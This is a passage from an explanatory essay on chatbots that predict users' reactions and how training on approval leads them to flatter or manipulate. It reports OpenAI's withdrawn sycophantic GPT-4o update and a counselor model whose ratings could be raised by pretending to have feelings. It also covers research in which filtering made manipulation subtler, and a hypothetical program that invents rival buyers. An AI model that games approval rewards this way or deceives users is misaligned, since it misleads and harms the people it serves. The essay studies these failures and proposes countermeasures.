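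A milder version of the problem did reach real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another reward that had been keeping the problem in check. Early tests had suggested that users liked the new version. The model was agreeable to everyone, which doesn't require forecasting how a particular user will react.

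Simulated ratings have the same problem. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, GPT-3.5 filled in a questionnaire to train the counselor. The items covered whether the therapist "shared its feelings with me" and "made me feel close to it", as well as motivation and learning, but not whether the patient later smoked less. A program could raise its score by pretending to have feelings. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge the danger of rewarding superficial qualities, and report that the judge's scores agreed only moderately with human assessments.

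Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures: adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples. These reduced the harmful behavior in some situations but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler. A filter removes only the manipulation it recognizes, so training can favor the manipulation it misses.

A more promising approach is to reward something other than immediate approval. CollabLLM's training, for example, compared finished work such as code with a reference answer, so flattering the simulated user didn't help the work pass that check. Conversations with real users have no reference answer, but developers could ask users a week later whether the advice had worked. These ratings would take longer to collect and there would be fewer of them, and a user who still believed a falsehood might still give a good one. Developers should also check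 the users whose behavior changed most, since an average can hide harm to a few.

### Foresight on the user's side

Teachers, counselors and mediators also need to predict reactions. A teacher must predict which explanation will confuse a student, and a counselor must predict which question will make a client defensive. A chatbot that couldn't do this would be less useful and might sometimes be dangerous. In the CollabLLM study, real people benefited when the assistant had learned to ask questions that helped later in the conversation. Restricting all forecasting of reactions would remove this benefit along with the risk.

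Lee can better judge the program by its goal and its methods. He can ask whose goal it serves and whether its messages would still work if he knew how it had chosen them. Suppose the program predicts that he worries about repairs and tells him, truthfully, that the brakes are new. That message would still work if he knew about the prediction, because it's true. If the program instead predicts that he fears missing out and invents two other buyers, the message works only as long as he doesn't know what it did.

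Designers need to choose the outcome a program forecasts carefully, even when they mean well. A program that suggested the reply with the lowest forecast risk of a personal attack might favor replies that drive angry Wikipedia editors away, so it should also forecast whether those editors will still be contributing a month later.
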